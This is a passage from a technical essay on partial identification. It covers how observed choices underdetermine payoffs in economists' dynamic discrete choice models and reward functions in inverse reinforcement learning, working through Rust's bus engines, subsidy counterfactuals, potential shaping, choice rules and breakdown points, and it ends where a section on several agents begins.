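In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. Keeping an engine that has run *x* miles means paying its running cost, *c*(*x*). Replacing it costs φ(*x*) plus *c*(0), the running cost of a fresh engine. The replacement cost φ(*x*) may depend on mileage because a worn engine resells for less.

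Each option also has a random shock that the manager sees and the researcher doesn't, such as a mechanic being free that day. The manager chooses the option with the higher total value, meaning this month's payoff plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Under the usual assumption about the shocks (independent draws from what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution), the probability *p* of replacing an engine at a given mileage satisfies

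value of replacing − value of keeping = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the manager replaces 10% of engines at some mileage, replacing an engine is worth 2.2 units less than keeping it, in units set by the spread of the shocks. A payoff of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it implies that the manager would replace half of the engines.

The choices therefore reveal the difference between the value of keeping the engine and the value of replacing it at each mileage. The payoffs can't be recovered from that difference, because it doesn't determine either value separately and because each value combines this month's payoff with the expected future. A manager who seldom replaces engines at 100,000 miles may have low running costs, or may expect replacement to be cheaper later.

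Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show by counting why choices alone don't determine payoffs. Rust's model of engine replacement has 90 mileage intervals and two actions, which gives 180 payoffs to find from only 90 observed probabilities, so 90 payoffs remain undetermined. Following work by Rust, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established in 2002 that this many remain undetermined even if the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. Rust determined the rest by assuming that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a fresh engine costs nothing to run.

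### What setting a payoff to zero does

Choices don't fully determine payoffs, so researchers often set one action's payoff to zero in every state. In a one-off choice this is mostly harmless, since only differences between payoffs affect what people do. In a repeated choice it is an assumption about the world, because the state includes what the agent did before. For example, setting the payoff for being out of a market to zero also assumes that a firm gets nothing when it leaves.

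Kalouptsidi and her coauthors illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it enters and a fixed cost in each later period it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. The researcher knows the firm's operating profits and choice probabilities, but not these three amounts. The table gives their true values and the estimates under two common assumptions.

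| | True value | Estimate if scrap value is set to 0 | Estimate if fixed cost is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

All three columns produce exactly the same behavior. Compared with the true costs, the next column makes the firm better off by 9.5 when it enters, worse off by 0.5 in each later period it stays, and worse off by 10 when it leaves. These differences are equivalent to a loan of 9.5, with interest of 0.5 a period and a repayment of 10 at the end. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so a repayment of 10 next period is worth 9.5 today, and the loan has no net value to the firm however long it stays. A firm already in the market owes the equivalent of 10 whether it stays or leaves. The loan therefore never changes which option is best, so we can't tell from the firm's choices whether it exists.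 The last column is a loan in the other direction, in which the firm pays 104.5 on entry, collects 5.5 in each later period it stays, and gets 110 back when it leaves.

For buses, the equivalent is a debt that depends on the engine's mileage. Each month the company repays the present balance and borrows the discounted expected balance for next month. We can choose any balance for each of the 90 mileage intervals, which accounts for the 90 free payoffs. (With reward functions, the same construction is called potential shaping.)

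### Which predictions the ambiguity affects

Economists usually estimate such models to predict the effect of a policy. Every payoff function that fits the data may give the same prediction, in which case the prediction is identified in Koopmans's sense even if the payoffs are not.

One subsidy for the simulated firm takes 0.9 off the entry cost, and another takes 10% off. The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are the same. The table gives the probability that the firm enters when demand is low.

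| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The flat subsidy has the same effect in each column because it doesn't change the loan. The percentage subsidy rescales the part of the loan that the firm receives on entry but not the later payments, so the loan's net value is no longer zero. With scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, and taking 10% off it makes entry slightly less attractive, so a researcher would conclude that the subsidy discourages entry.

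The general condition needs some notation. Let F*ₐ* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, let β be the discount factor, and let *J* be any action chosen as a reference. Define

A*ₐ* = (I − βF*ₐ*)(I − βF*_J*)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A*ₐ* converts a change in the unknown payoffs of *J* into the change in the payoffs of *a* that would leave behavior the same. Now suppose that a policy multiplies the payoffs of each action *a* by a matrix H*ₐ* and adds amounts fixed in advance. The effect on behavior is identified exactly when, for every action *a* other than *J*,

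H*ₐ*A*ₐ* = Ã*ₐ*H*_J*

where Ã*ₐ* is the same matrix as A*ₐ*, computed with the probabilities that apply after the policy. In other words, changes in payoffs that canceled out before the policy must still cancel out after it. The amounts added don't appear in the condition, so a flat subsidy always passes. The 10% subsidy changes the payoffs of entering but not those of staying out, so it fails. Researchers can check the condition without knowing any payoffs, because it depends only on the policy and on how the states evolve.

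It also applies to Rust's exercise, in which he varied the replacement cost to work out a demand curve for engines. The prediction is identified if the cost rises by a fixed amount, but not if it rises by a percentage, as when mechanics' wages go up. Kalouptsidi and her coauthors prove that only three changes to payoffs keep predictions identified however the states evolve: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying all payoffs by one number, and adding the same amount to every payoff. Predictions also stay identified when an option is removed, if the states and the way they evolve don't change. They usually don't stay identified when the way the states evolve changes, unless the change affects only a part of the payoffs that the data already determine.

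The same authors tested the point on US farmland, using a model of owners who decide each year whether to plant crops. One version set the fixed payoff from not planting to zero, and the other estimated it from land sale prices. Both gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by a little under 6%. Their predictions differed for a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, designed to cost farmers a tenth of what they save by leaving a field fallow for a year. The first version predicted 32% more cropland, and the second predicted less. In the first version, planting after a fallow year appeared to cost $2,584 an acre, compared with $722 for replanting a field straight after a crop. The estimated saving from a fallow year was therefore negative, which turned the tax into a subsidy.

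A statistical test using land prices rejected the assumption of zero. The test itself assumes that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner, but a zero also implies that a tax on fertilizer would expand cropland by a third, which is hard to believe.

### Bounds on the remaining predictions

When observed choices don't identify a prediction, a researcher can still report the range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) finds the largest and smallest effects that any payoff function allows, given the observed choices and the researcher's other assumptions. For a single number, such as an average effect, the range of possible answers (the identified set) is an interval, and a standard optimization program can find its endpoints.

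They tried this on a simulated firm like the one above, with a subsidy that cuts entry costs by 20%. The true long-run effect is to reduce the share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because a firm that can re-enter cheaply also leaves more readily.

| Assumptions | Change in share of time active (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating profits known, staying out pays 0, entry and fixed costs not negative | −12.4 to 0 |
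| 2. Also: profits rise with demand, a firm's first period doesn't repay its entry cost, and staying forever does on average | −12.4 to −3.4 |
| 3. Also: scrap value doesn't depend on demand | −12.4 to −4.2 |

The first row already rules out any increase in activity, and the second establishes that activity falls. The third assumption reduces the set of payoffs that fit from a two-dimensional region to a line, but it adds little to the prediction about activity because most of the payoffs it excludes didn't determine the ends of the interval. The first two assumptions together also rule out a scrap value of zero, so in this example a researcher who made the usual assumption that it is zero could discover that this was false.

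### Inequalities from firms' choices

Revealed preference also applies to firms, with profit in place of utility. Suppose retail chains all pay the same yearly cost F to keep a store open. Before that cost, the last store each chain opened added an average of $1.3 million a year to its profits, and one more store would have added an average of $0.9 million. If the chains chose the most profitable number of stores, the last store was worth opening and the next one wasn't, so F is between $0.9 million and $1.3 million.

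A single chain might have misjudged and opened a store that added only $0.5 million, which would make its inequality false in hindsight. Averaging over many chains removes such errors if the chains are not wrong in the same direction. The two conditions are therefore stated as inequalities on averages, called moment inequalities.

This method only requires comparing what a firm did with one thing it could have done instead. In their review *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021) count this among its advantages, because some problems are too complicated to expect either the researcher or the firm to work out the best action. However, some firms supply only one of the inequalities. If a chain has no stores, we can infer that a first store wasn't worth the cost, which puts a lower limit on its F but no upper limit. If costs differ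 between chains, those with no stores may have the highest costs, so the average over all chains has no upper limit unless the researcher assumes one.

Analyzing how firms enter a market now and leave it later requires the dynamic model, which Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply to real data on 64 Colombian makers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991. As in the retail example, they bound what they can't observe by assuming that firms choose in their own interest, but they don't average inequalities. Das, Roberts and Tybout used the same data in 2007 to compare three ways of subsidizing exports. They assumed that a firm gets nothing when it stops exporting and that its entry and fixed costs never change. They ranked a subsidy on export revenue first, a subsidy on fixed costs second and a subsidy on entry costs last. The table gives the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy under the three sets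 of assumptions above.

| | Assumption 1 | Assumptions 1 and 2 | Assumptions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value throughout because it adds known amounts to known profits. It ranks first once assumption 2 is in place, so that part of the earlier result doesn't depend on the zero. The order of the other two subsidies depends on assumption 3. If what a firm recovers when it leaves can vary with the exchange rate or foreign demand, an entry subsidy may return more than a fixed-cost subsidy.

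These ranges don't include sampling error, which is large with 64 firms. Under all three assumptions, the 90% confidence interval runs from 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and from 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. Because these intervals overlap, even a government that accepted every assumption would have reason to doubt the ranking of the two subsidies.

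## The set of rewards that explain a policy

The economists in the last section found a set of payoff functions that fit a firm's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar object, the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. The two differ mainly in what they assume about choices. In Rust's model, random shocks affect the manager's decisions, so the share of engines he replaces shows how close the two options are in value. Here we assume that the agent always takes a best action, so its behavior shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

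### From one reward to all of them

Ng and Russell described this set and suggested ways to pick one reward from it. For the next twenty years, other researchers mostly added more ways to pick one. One of these, maximum entropy, assumes the agent's behavior is as random as the data allow and chooses the reward that corresponds to that behavior.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied how an observer's errors about the environment and the agent affect the recovered reward. The effect on a single reward would have depended on the rule used to select it, so they analyzed the whole set of rewards that explain the agent's policy. They define an IRL algorithm as a choice function that takes a problem and returns one member of this set.

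They still expected somebody to choose a reward eventually, and the choice mattered. In tests on 200 randomly generated environments, picking a reward at random from the estimated set did worse than three more deliberate rules. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the approach postpones the selection of a reward, which seems the right word, because the ambiguity is still there. According to Lazzati and colleagues, the feasible set has become a common framework for theoretical work on IRL. (Metelli is one of them, but other groups use it too.)

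### A formula for every reward in the set

The definition lets us test a reward that somebody proposes. With a little algebra we can also write down every reward that passes.

Let V(*s*) be the value of the observed policy when the agent starts in state *s*. Suppose the agent takes some action *a* in state *s* and then goes back to its usual policy. It collects *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[V(*s′*)], where *s′* is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no such one-time deviation gains anything:

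*r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[V(*s′*)] ≤ V(*s*)

The two sides are equal for the actions that the agent does take. For the others, call the shortfall ζ(*s*, *a*), the penalty for that action. Rearranging gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = V(*s*) − γE[V(*s′*)] − ζ(*s*, *a*)

where ζ is never negative and is zero for every action the agent takes. Every reward in the feasible set therefore has this form.

The converse also holds. Choose any number V for each state and any non-negative penalty for each action not taken, and compute the reward from the formula. Along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the V terms add up to

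(V(*s*₀) − γV(*s*₁)) + γ(V(*s*₁) − γV(*s*₂)) + … = V(*s*₀)

because everything after the first term cancels. So any policy collects V(*s*₀) minus the discounted penalties it incurs along the way. The observed policy incurs none, so no other policy can beat it. If all the penalties for actions not taken are above zero, it is also the only optimal policy.

Metelli and colleagues, who published this formula in 2021, point out that only the penalties depend on what the agent does, and only the V part depends on how the environment works. An observer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't determine the set from behavior alone. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who prefers a treasure to a carrot but doesn't recommend the path to it because the treasure is so hard to reach.

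### An example with two states

An agent can be in state A or state B. In each state, it can stay or move to the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. We see it move from A to B and then stay in B. The table gives the formula for each of the four rewards, then three members of the set.

| | Formula | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 V(A) − ζ(A) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
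| Move from A | V(A) − 0.9 V(B) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in B | 0.1 V(B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from B | V(B) − 0.9 V(A) − ζ(B) | 0 | −1 | −19 |
| Chosen V(A), V(B) | | 9, 10 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Chosen ζ(A), ζ(B) | | 0.9, 1.9 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Reward 1 gives 1 for each step spent staying in B and 0 otherwise. We can check without the formula that the observed policy is optimal for this reward. Staying in B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and moving there from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent stayed in A for one step first, it would get 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 9. If it left B and came straight back, it would get 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 instead of 10.

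Reward 2 is −1 whenever the agent takes an action that the observed policy doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The observed policy collects 0 and every other policy collects less, but this reward doesn't favor being in B over being in A.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note in *Offline Inverse RL* that we can always build a reward that makes a policy optimal, by giving 0 for what the agent does and −1 for anything else. Assuming optimality alone therefore rules out no policy. Unlike a shopper's purchases, which can violate Afriat's axiom, a policy can fail such a test only if we also restrict what the reward may depend on.

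The example also shows that the formula should subtract the expected value of the next state. Lindner and colleagues extended the formula to tasks that last a fixed number of steps, but their printed version adds this value by mistake. The first line of their proof correctly subtracts it, and the second line adds it. Metelli and colleagues used a minus sign when they restated the result in 2023.

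The plus sign gives wrong answers. Take V(A) = 1, V(B) = 0 and no penalties. With a plus sign, staying in A pays 1.9 a step, or 19 in total, while moving to B pays 1 once and then nothing, so an agent with this reward would never leave A. With the minus sign, staying in A pays 0.1 a step. That adds up to 1, which is exactly what moving pays. (The slip doesn't spoil the bound that Lindner and colleagues derive for errors in the reward, because the bound uses absolute values.)

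### Potential shaping

Reward 3 is positive when the agent stays in A and zero when it stays in B. It is 20 when the agent leaves A and −19 when it goes back, so the agent leaves and doesn't return. Someone who read only the two values for staying would wrongly conclude that the agent wants to be in A.

Rewards 2 and 3 have the same penalties and differ only in V, a kind of change called potential shaping. Shaping assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to every reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. (The formula above uses the opposite signs, so its V is the negative of the potential. The set is the same because V can be any number.) By the canceling argument, shaping changes what every policy collects from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy remains best by the same margin. Economists had described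 the same kind of change earlier, in the example of the simulated firm's loan.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, that any change to the reward apart from shaping and multiplying by a positive number may make the agent do worse in some environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the first result to Porteus in 1975 and adds that the converse needs an assumption about the transitions. The converse concerns changes that are safe in every environment. In a single environment, other changes can keep one policy optimal, such as raising the penalty for an action the agent never takes.

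With shaping we can set V to zero in every state, which leaves only the penalties. Reward 1 then becomes a penalty of 0.9 for staying in A and 1.9 for leaving B. Reward 2 is already in this form, with a penalty of 1 for each. The meaningful difference between them is therefore the relative size of the penalties, since leaving B is about twice as bad as staying in A under reward 1 and equally bad under reward 2. The agent's behavior can't show which ratio is correct, because the agent never stays in A or leaves B.

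### The shape of the set

If we eliminate V and ζ from the table, two conditions on the four rewards remain:

*r*(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 *r*(A, move) + 0.9 *r*(B, stay)

*r*(B, move) + 0.9 *r*(A, move) ≤ 1.9 *r*(B, stay)

The first condition compares staying in A forever with moving to B and staying there. The second compares a round trip from B to A and back with two steps of staying in B. They correspond to the warehouse conditions *v* ≥ *p* and *v* ≤ 4*p*.

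The set is a cone, like the wedge of weights in the warehouse, so adding two rewards in the set gives another reward in the set. It is also very large. The behavior gives us two inequalities and no equations for the four unknown rewards, so the set fills a four-dimensional region. In general, if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, we get one inequality for each action it doesn't take there, and no equations.

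We do get equations if the agent sometimes stays in A and sometimes moves. If it is always optimal, both actions must be equally good, so the first condition must hold with equality. How often it takes each action makes no difference, as Metelli and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper. A single visit in which the agent stays in A by mistake would therefore rule out reward 1, under which staying is 0.9 worse than moving. Exact optimality is thus a risky assumption for agents that sometimes make mistakes.

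Normalizing the rewards bounds the cone. The 2023 paper keeps every reward between −1 and 1, which turns the cone into a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Kim and colleagues instead use nonnegative rewards that sum to 1. Under their normalization, the possible rewards in the example form a tetrahedron, and each of the two conditions cuts off a piece. Reward 1 is already in the tetrahedron. Reward 2 is in it after we add 1 to each of its four numbers, which is a form of shaping, and divide by 2 to get 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

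Restricting what the reward can depend on shrinks the set much more. Many researchers, starting with Ng and Russell, have assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Staying in A then gives the same immediate reward as moving from A, and likewise for B, so both conditions reduce to *r*(A) ≤ *r*(B). Rewards 1, 2 and 3 all drop out, and the observer learns that the agent likes B at least as much as A. The optimality assumption can now fail too. If the agent moved back and forth forever, the only rewards of this kind that could explain it would be equal in both states, and those make every policy optimal. The reward may not depend only on the state, though. For example, a warehouse robot that loses reward for breaking a vase may care about what it did as well as where it ended up.

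The set also depends on the discount factor γ, which an observer may not know. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines the feasible set as pairs of a reward and a discount factor. Suppose the reward is 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for moving. Staying in A forever has value 1/(1 − γ), and moving to B and staying there has value 2γ/(1 − γ), so this reward explains the move only if γ is at least 0.5.

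### The set as a linear program

We can also describe the set using each policy's occupancy, which is the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the numbers sum to 1. If our agent starts in A, its occupancy is 0.1 for moving from A and 0.9 for staying in B. An agent that stays in A forever has an occupancy of 1 for that action. One that always moves has about 0.53 for moving from A and 0.47 for moving from B.

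A policy's average reward per step is its occupancy multiplied by the rewards and summed, so finding the best policy is a linear problem. The achievable occupancies form a polytope, in this case a triangle with those three policies at its corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction. The feasible rewards are the directions in which the observed policy's corner is at least as far as any other, and they form the normal cone at that corner. Comparing our agent's corner with the other two gives the same two conditions as before.

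This comparison is impractical in larger problems, because the number of corners explodes. With 20 states and 4 actions there can be about a trillion policies that always take the same action in each state. Kim and colleagues use a much shorter test, which comes from the theory of linear programming. A reward belongs to the set if we can find a number *v*(*s*) for each state such that

*v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s′*)] ≥ *r*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action

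and *v* at the starting state equals what the agent collects from there. The first line makes *v* an upper limit on what any policy can collect, by the same canceling as before, and the second requirement means that the agent reaches the limit. For reward 1, *v*(A) = 9 and *v*(B) = 10 pass. With 20 states and 4 actions, the test has 80 inequalities and one equation. They are linear in *r* and *v* together, so ordinary optimization software can check whether a reward fits, or find the largest and smallest value that some combination of rewards can take within the set.

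The penalty ζ is the gap between the two sides of each inequality. The linear program forces it to zero only for actions the agent takes in states it reaches. When the agent starts in A, it reaches both states, so this restriction has no effect.

### States the agent never visits

Now suppose the agent starts in B and stays there, so nobody ever sees it in A. For a reward to be feasible, must the agent's policy be optimal only from B, or from A as well?

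In 2021, Metelli and colleagues required the policy to be optimal in every state. This suited their setting, where the observer could ask what the agent would do in any state. An observer with only recordings doesn't know the policy in A and would have to guess it to apply this strict definition. The 2023 paper's estimate of the policy, for example, assumes that the agent chooses at random in any state without data, so under the strict definition every action there must be optimal. This is harmless in the paper, because the observer can sample every state, but with recordings alone it would exclude most rewards for no reason.

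Lazzati and colleagues proposed in 2024 to require only that the agent collect as much as possible from where it starts. Their set contains the strict one, and the two are the same if the agent visits every state. For an agent that starts in B and stays there, the conditions are

*r*(B, move) + 0.9 *r*(A, move) ≤ 1.9 *r*(B, stay)

*r*(B, move) + 9 *r*(A, stay) ≤ 10 *r*(B, stay)

The round trip appears again, but the second condition now compares staying in B with moving to A and staying there. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in B, 1.1 for staying in A and 0 for moving. From B, moving to A has a value of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, less than the 10 from staying, so the agent stays. If someone put it in A, it would stay there too. The strict set for an agent that moves from A to B excludes this reward function because, given the other two rewards, that set allows at most 0.9 for staying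 in A.

The wider definition therefore includes rewards under which the agent would behave differently in A, as long as going there isn't worthwhile. If moving from B to A gives a reward of -100, the agent would never leave B even if staying in A gave a reward of 12 per step and staying in B gave 1. If no route leads from B to A, the rewards in A can be anything.

Lazzati and colleagues justify their definition by arguing that if we want a new agent to perform well from the same starting point, it doesn't matter what it would do in a place it never reaches. That justification doesn't help someone who wants to know what the original agent would do in A. I think the wider set is still the right one for them, but my reason comes from the theory of bounds rather than from the paper.

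The wider set is the union of the strict sets for every way the agent might act in A. It contains every goal that fits what the observer saw, whereas a strict set based on a guess about how the agent acts in A leaves out goals that fit the observations but not the guess.

Recordings can also leave the observer unsure where an untried action leads. If nobody has seen the agent move from B, moving might take it to A or might do nothing. Lazzati and colleagues therefore report two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit however the untried actions work, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one way they could work. With staying in B worth 1 and moving worth nothing, a reward of 1.1 for staying in A is in both sets. A reward of 2 is only in the outer set, because it fits if moving from B does nothing, but not if moving takes the agent to A and the agent can stay there.

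## How assumptions about rationality change the set

The sets in the last section all depend on the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake, so a single mistake can rule out its true reward. Allowing for mistakes requires a different assumption about how goals lead to behavior. Such an assumption is called a choice rule, and every identified set of goals depends on one.

### Four choice rules

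Under exact optimization, the agent always takes an option with the highest value. A looser rule lets it take any option whose value is within ε of the highest, where the observer states ε in advance. Neither rule specifies how often the agent takes each allowed option.

Some rules for how an agent chooses allow for noise. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(*s*, *a*)), where Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. If β is 0, the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, it approaches exact optimization. Under the maximum causal entropy rule, the agent maximizes its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, now and later, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices.

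The two noisy rules give the same probabilities for a single isolated choice when β = 1/α, but they can differ over a sequence of choices. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten prizes worth 0.9 each, from which the agent takes one. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the first door 52% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, the entropy rule adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the value of the second room because it offers ten options, so the agent takes the second door 90% of the time even though the prizes there are worth less. Rust's bus manager follows the same formula as the entropy rule, because a manager who will see new random shocks each month also gains from having more options.

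### What mistakes reveal

Suppose over many weeks the warehouse robot takes the wide aisle on 88% of Mondays and the narrow aisle on 73% of Tuesdays. A parcel is again worth 1 and a broken vase is worth −λ.

An exactly optimal robot would mix its choices only when they were equally good, which requires λ = 1 on Mondays and λ = 4 on Tuesdays, so no λ fits. A Boltzmann-rational robot satisfies

β(λ − 1) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 and β(4 − λ) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

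Adding the two equations gives β = 1, and then λ = 3.

| Choice rule | Values of λ that fit |
|---|---|
| Always takes a best option | None |
| Never loses more than ε parcels in a day | 4 − ε to 1 + ε (none if ε is below 1.5) |
| Takes the best option most often | Between 1 and 4 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 3 |

The third row uses only which aisle the robot prefers each day, and the fourth also uses how strong that preference is. The two-state example shows the same difference. Rewards 1 and 2 have the same optimal policy but different penalties (0.9 and 1.9 for reward 1, 1 and 1 for reward 2). A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would stay in A 29% of the time and leave B 13% of the time under reward 1, but would do each 27% of the time under reward 2.

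Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Under either noisy rule, the full policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. All the rewards that fit the policy therefore rank every policy in the same order. An exactly optimal policy doesn't determine that order, except in special cases such as an agent with one state and two actions.

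The extra information comes from the robot's mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about them. Narrowing λ from "between 1 and 4" to exactly 3 requires assuming that the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the reward it loses. Knowing λ also isn't enough to predict what the robot will do. With λ = 3 and β = 1, it would break a vase for half a parcel about 8% of the time, whereas the exactly optimal robot of the first section never would.

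### When the choice rule is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming a choice rule. They describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which is any function that turns rewards into policies. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and looks for reward-planner pairs that produce it.

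Every reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. The robot's reward could favor breaking vases, and a bad enough planner would still make it behave as it did on Monday and Tuesday. Watching the robot in more warehouses helps with the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied but not with this one, because the planner can be wrong in every warehouse. Whatever policy someone follows on the agent's behalf, some reward that fits the behavior would make them lose at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

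Scientists often deal with theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and show that this preference picks bad pairs. Running any pair produces the policy, so the policy takes at most slightly more code to describe than the simplest pair does. A little more code turns the policy into one of these pairs:

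- an agent with zero reward that follows the policy out of habit;
- an agent that maximizes its immediate reward and gets 1 for doing whatever the policy does;
- an agent that minimizes its immediate reward and gets −1 for doing whatever the policy does.

All three are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A description of a person that we would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects them, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or wine.

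One simple example is an agent that minimizes the negated reward. Suppose one robot maximizes parcels minus three times broken vases. A second robot has the opposite goal, three times broken vases minus parcels, but always picks the worst option for that goal. The two robots make the same choice in every warehouse, and describing the second takes only two extra minus signs.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, accepts that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful, but argues that preferences are different. The negated goal is harmless to an observer who only wants to predict the robot, but an assistant who believed it and wanted to help the robot would smash vases. Prediction also becomes a problem if the observer doesn't already know the entire policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. If the observer has seen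 only the robot's behavior on Monday and Tuesday, a free choice of planner leaves its behavior on Wednesday completely open.

Another reply is to learn the planner from data, by watching the agent on tasks where its goal is already clear, working out how it plans, and using the result on other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019, and Skalse and Abate report that the attempt met significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that the agent plans the same way on both kinds of task, which the observer can't check without knowing the goal on the second kind.

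Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a likely goal or roughly rational behavior, which observation alone can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. I find this convincing, and the assumptions needn't be strong. An agent that minimizes its reward does worse by that reward than one choosing at random, so assuming that the agent does at least as well as chance is enough to exclude the negated goal. Like exact optimality, that assumption doesn't exclude the habit with zero reward.

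### Relaxing optimality and the breakdown point

A stronger assumption of the same sort limits how much the agent can lose by choosing badly. In the earlier example, the observer saw the robot once each day, taking the wide aisle on Monday and the narrow one on Tuesday. If the robot may lose up to ε parcels a day, Monday's choice implies 9 ≥ 10 − λ − ε and Tuesday's implies 10 − λ ≥ 6 − ε, so λ lies between 1 − ε and 4 + ε.

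With ε = 0.5 the interval is 0.5 to 4.5, so the robot still minds breaking vases. At ε = 1 the interval reaches 0, so the robot may not care about vases at all and may have taken the wide aisle on Monday by mistake. The breakdown point of a conclusion is how far we can relax an assumption before the conclusion no longer holds for every objective in the set. For the conclusion that the robot minds breaking vases, it is one parcel a day, about a tenth of what the robot delivers, and a real robot could easily be that inefficient.

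As ε grows, we lose certainty about predictions sooner than about the goal, because ε widens the interval for λ and also lets the robot make a mistake in the new choice. For example, we can be sure that the robot will break a vase for 5 parcels only if 5 − λ is greater than ε for every λ up to 4 + ε, which requires ε to be below 0.5. We can be sure that it will spare a vase when breaking it would gain half a parcel only if ε is below 0.25.

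The idea of a breakdown point comes from econometrics. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace it to a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski. (Robust statistics uses the same term for something else.) Masten and Poirier start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it, whereas the usual analysis starts with assumptions and derives conclusions. In the employment survey, the conclusion that most adults have jobs holds only if more than a tenth of the non-respondents have one, so one tenth is also a breakdown point.

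When an analyst relaxes two assumptions at once, the breakdown point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. Suppose the robot's battery may also have mattered on Tuesday, by up to *b* parcels, so λ can be as high as 4 + *b* + ε. If the new choice uses no extra charge, the prediction about 5 parcels holds when *b* + 2ε is less than 1. An observer who allows for mistakes of 0.3 parcels can also allow for a battery effect of just under 0.4 parcels.

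Masten and Poirier applied the method to data on how serving as a child soldier in Uganda affected later wages. Their weaker conclusions still held when they relaxed both of their main assumptions together. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to relaxing one assumption, but not necessarily to relaxing the assumption that who became a soldier was as good as random.

### Learning from several imperfect agents

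Allowing for mistakes widens the set of objectives that fit the behavior when only one agent is observed. When several agents share a goal, observing the less competent ones can narrow the set.

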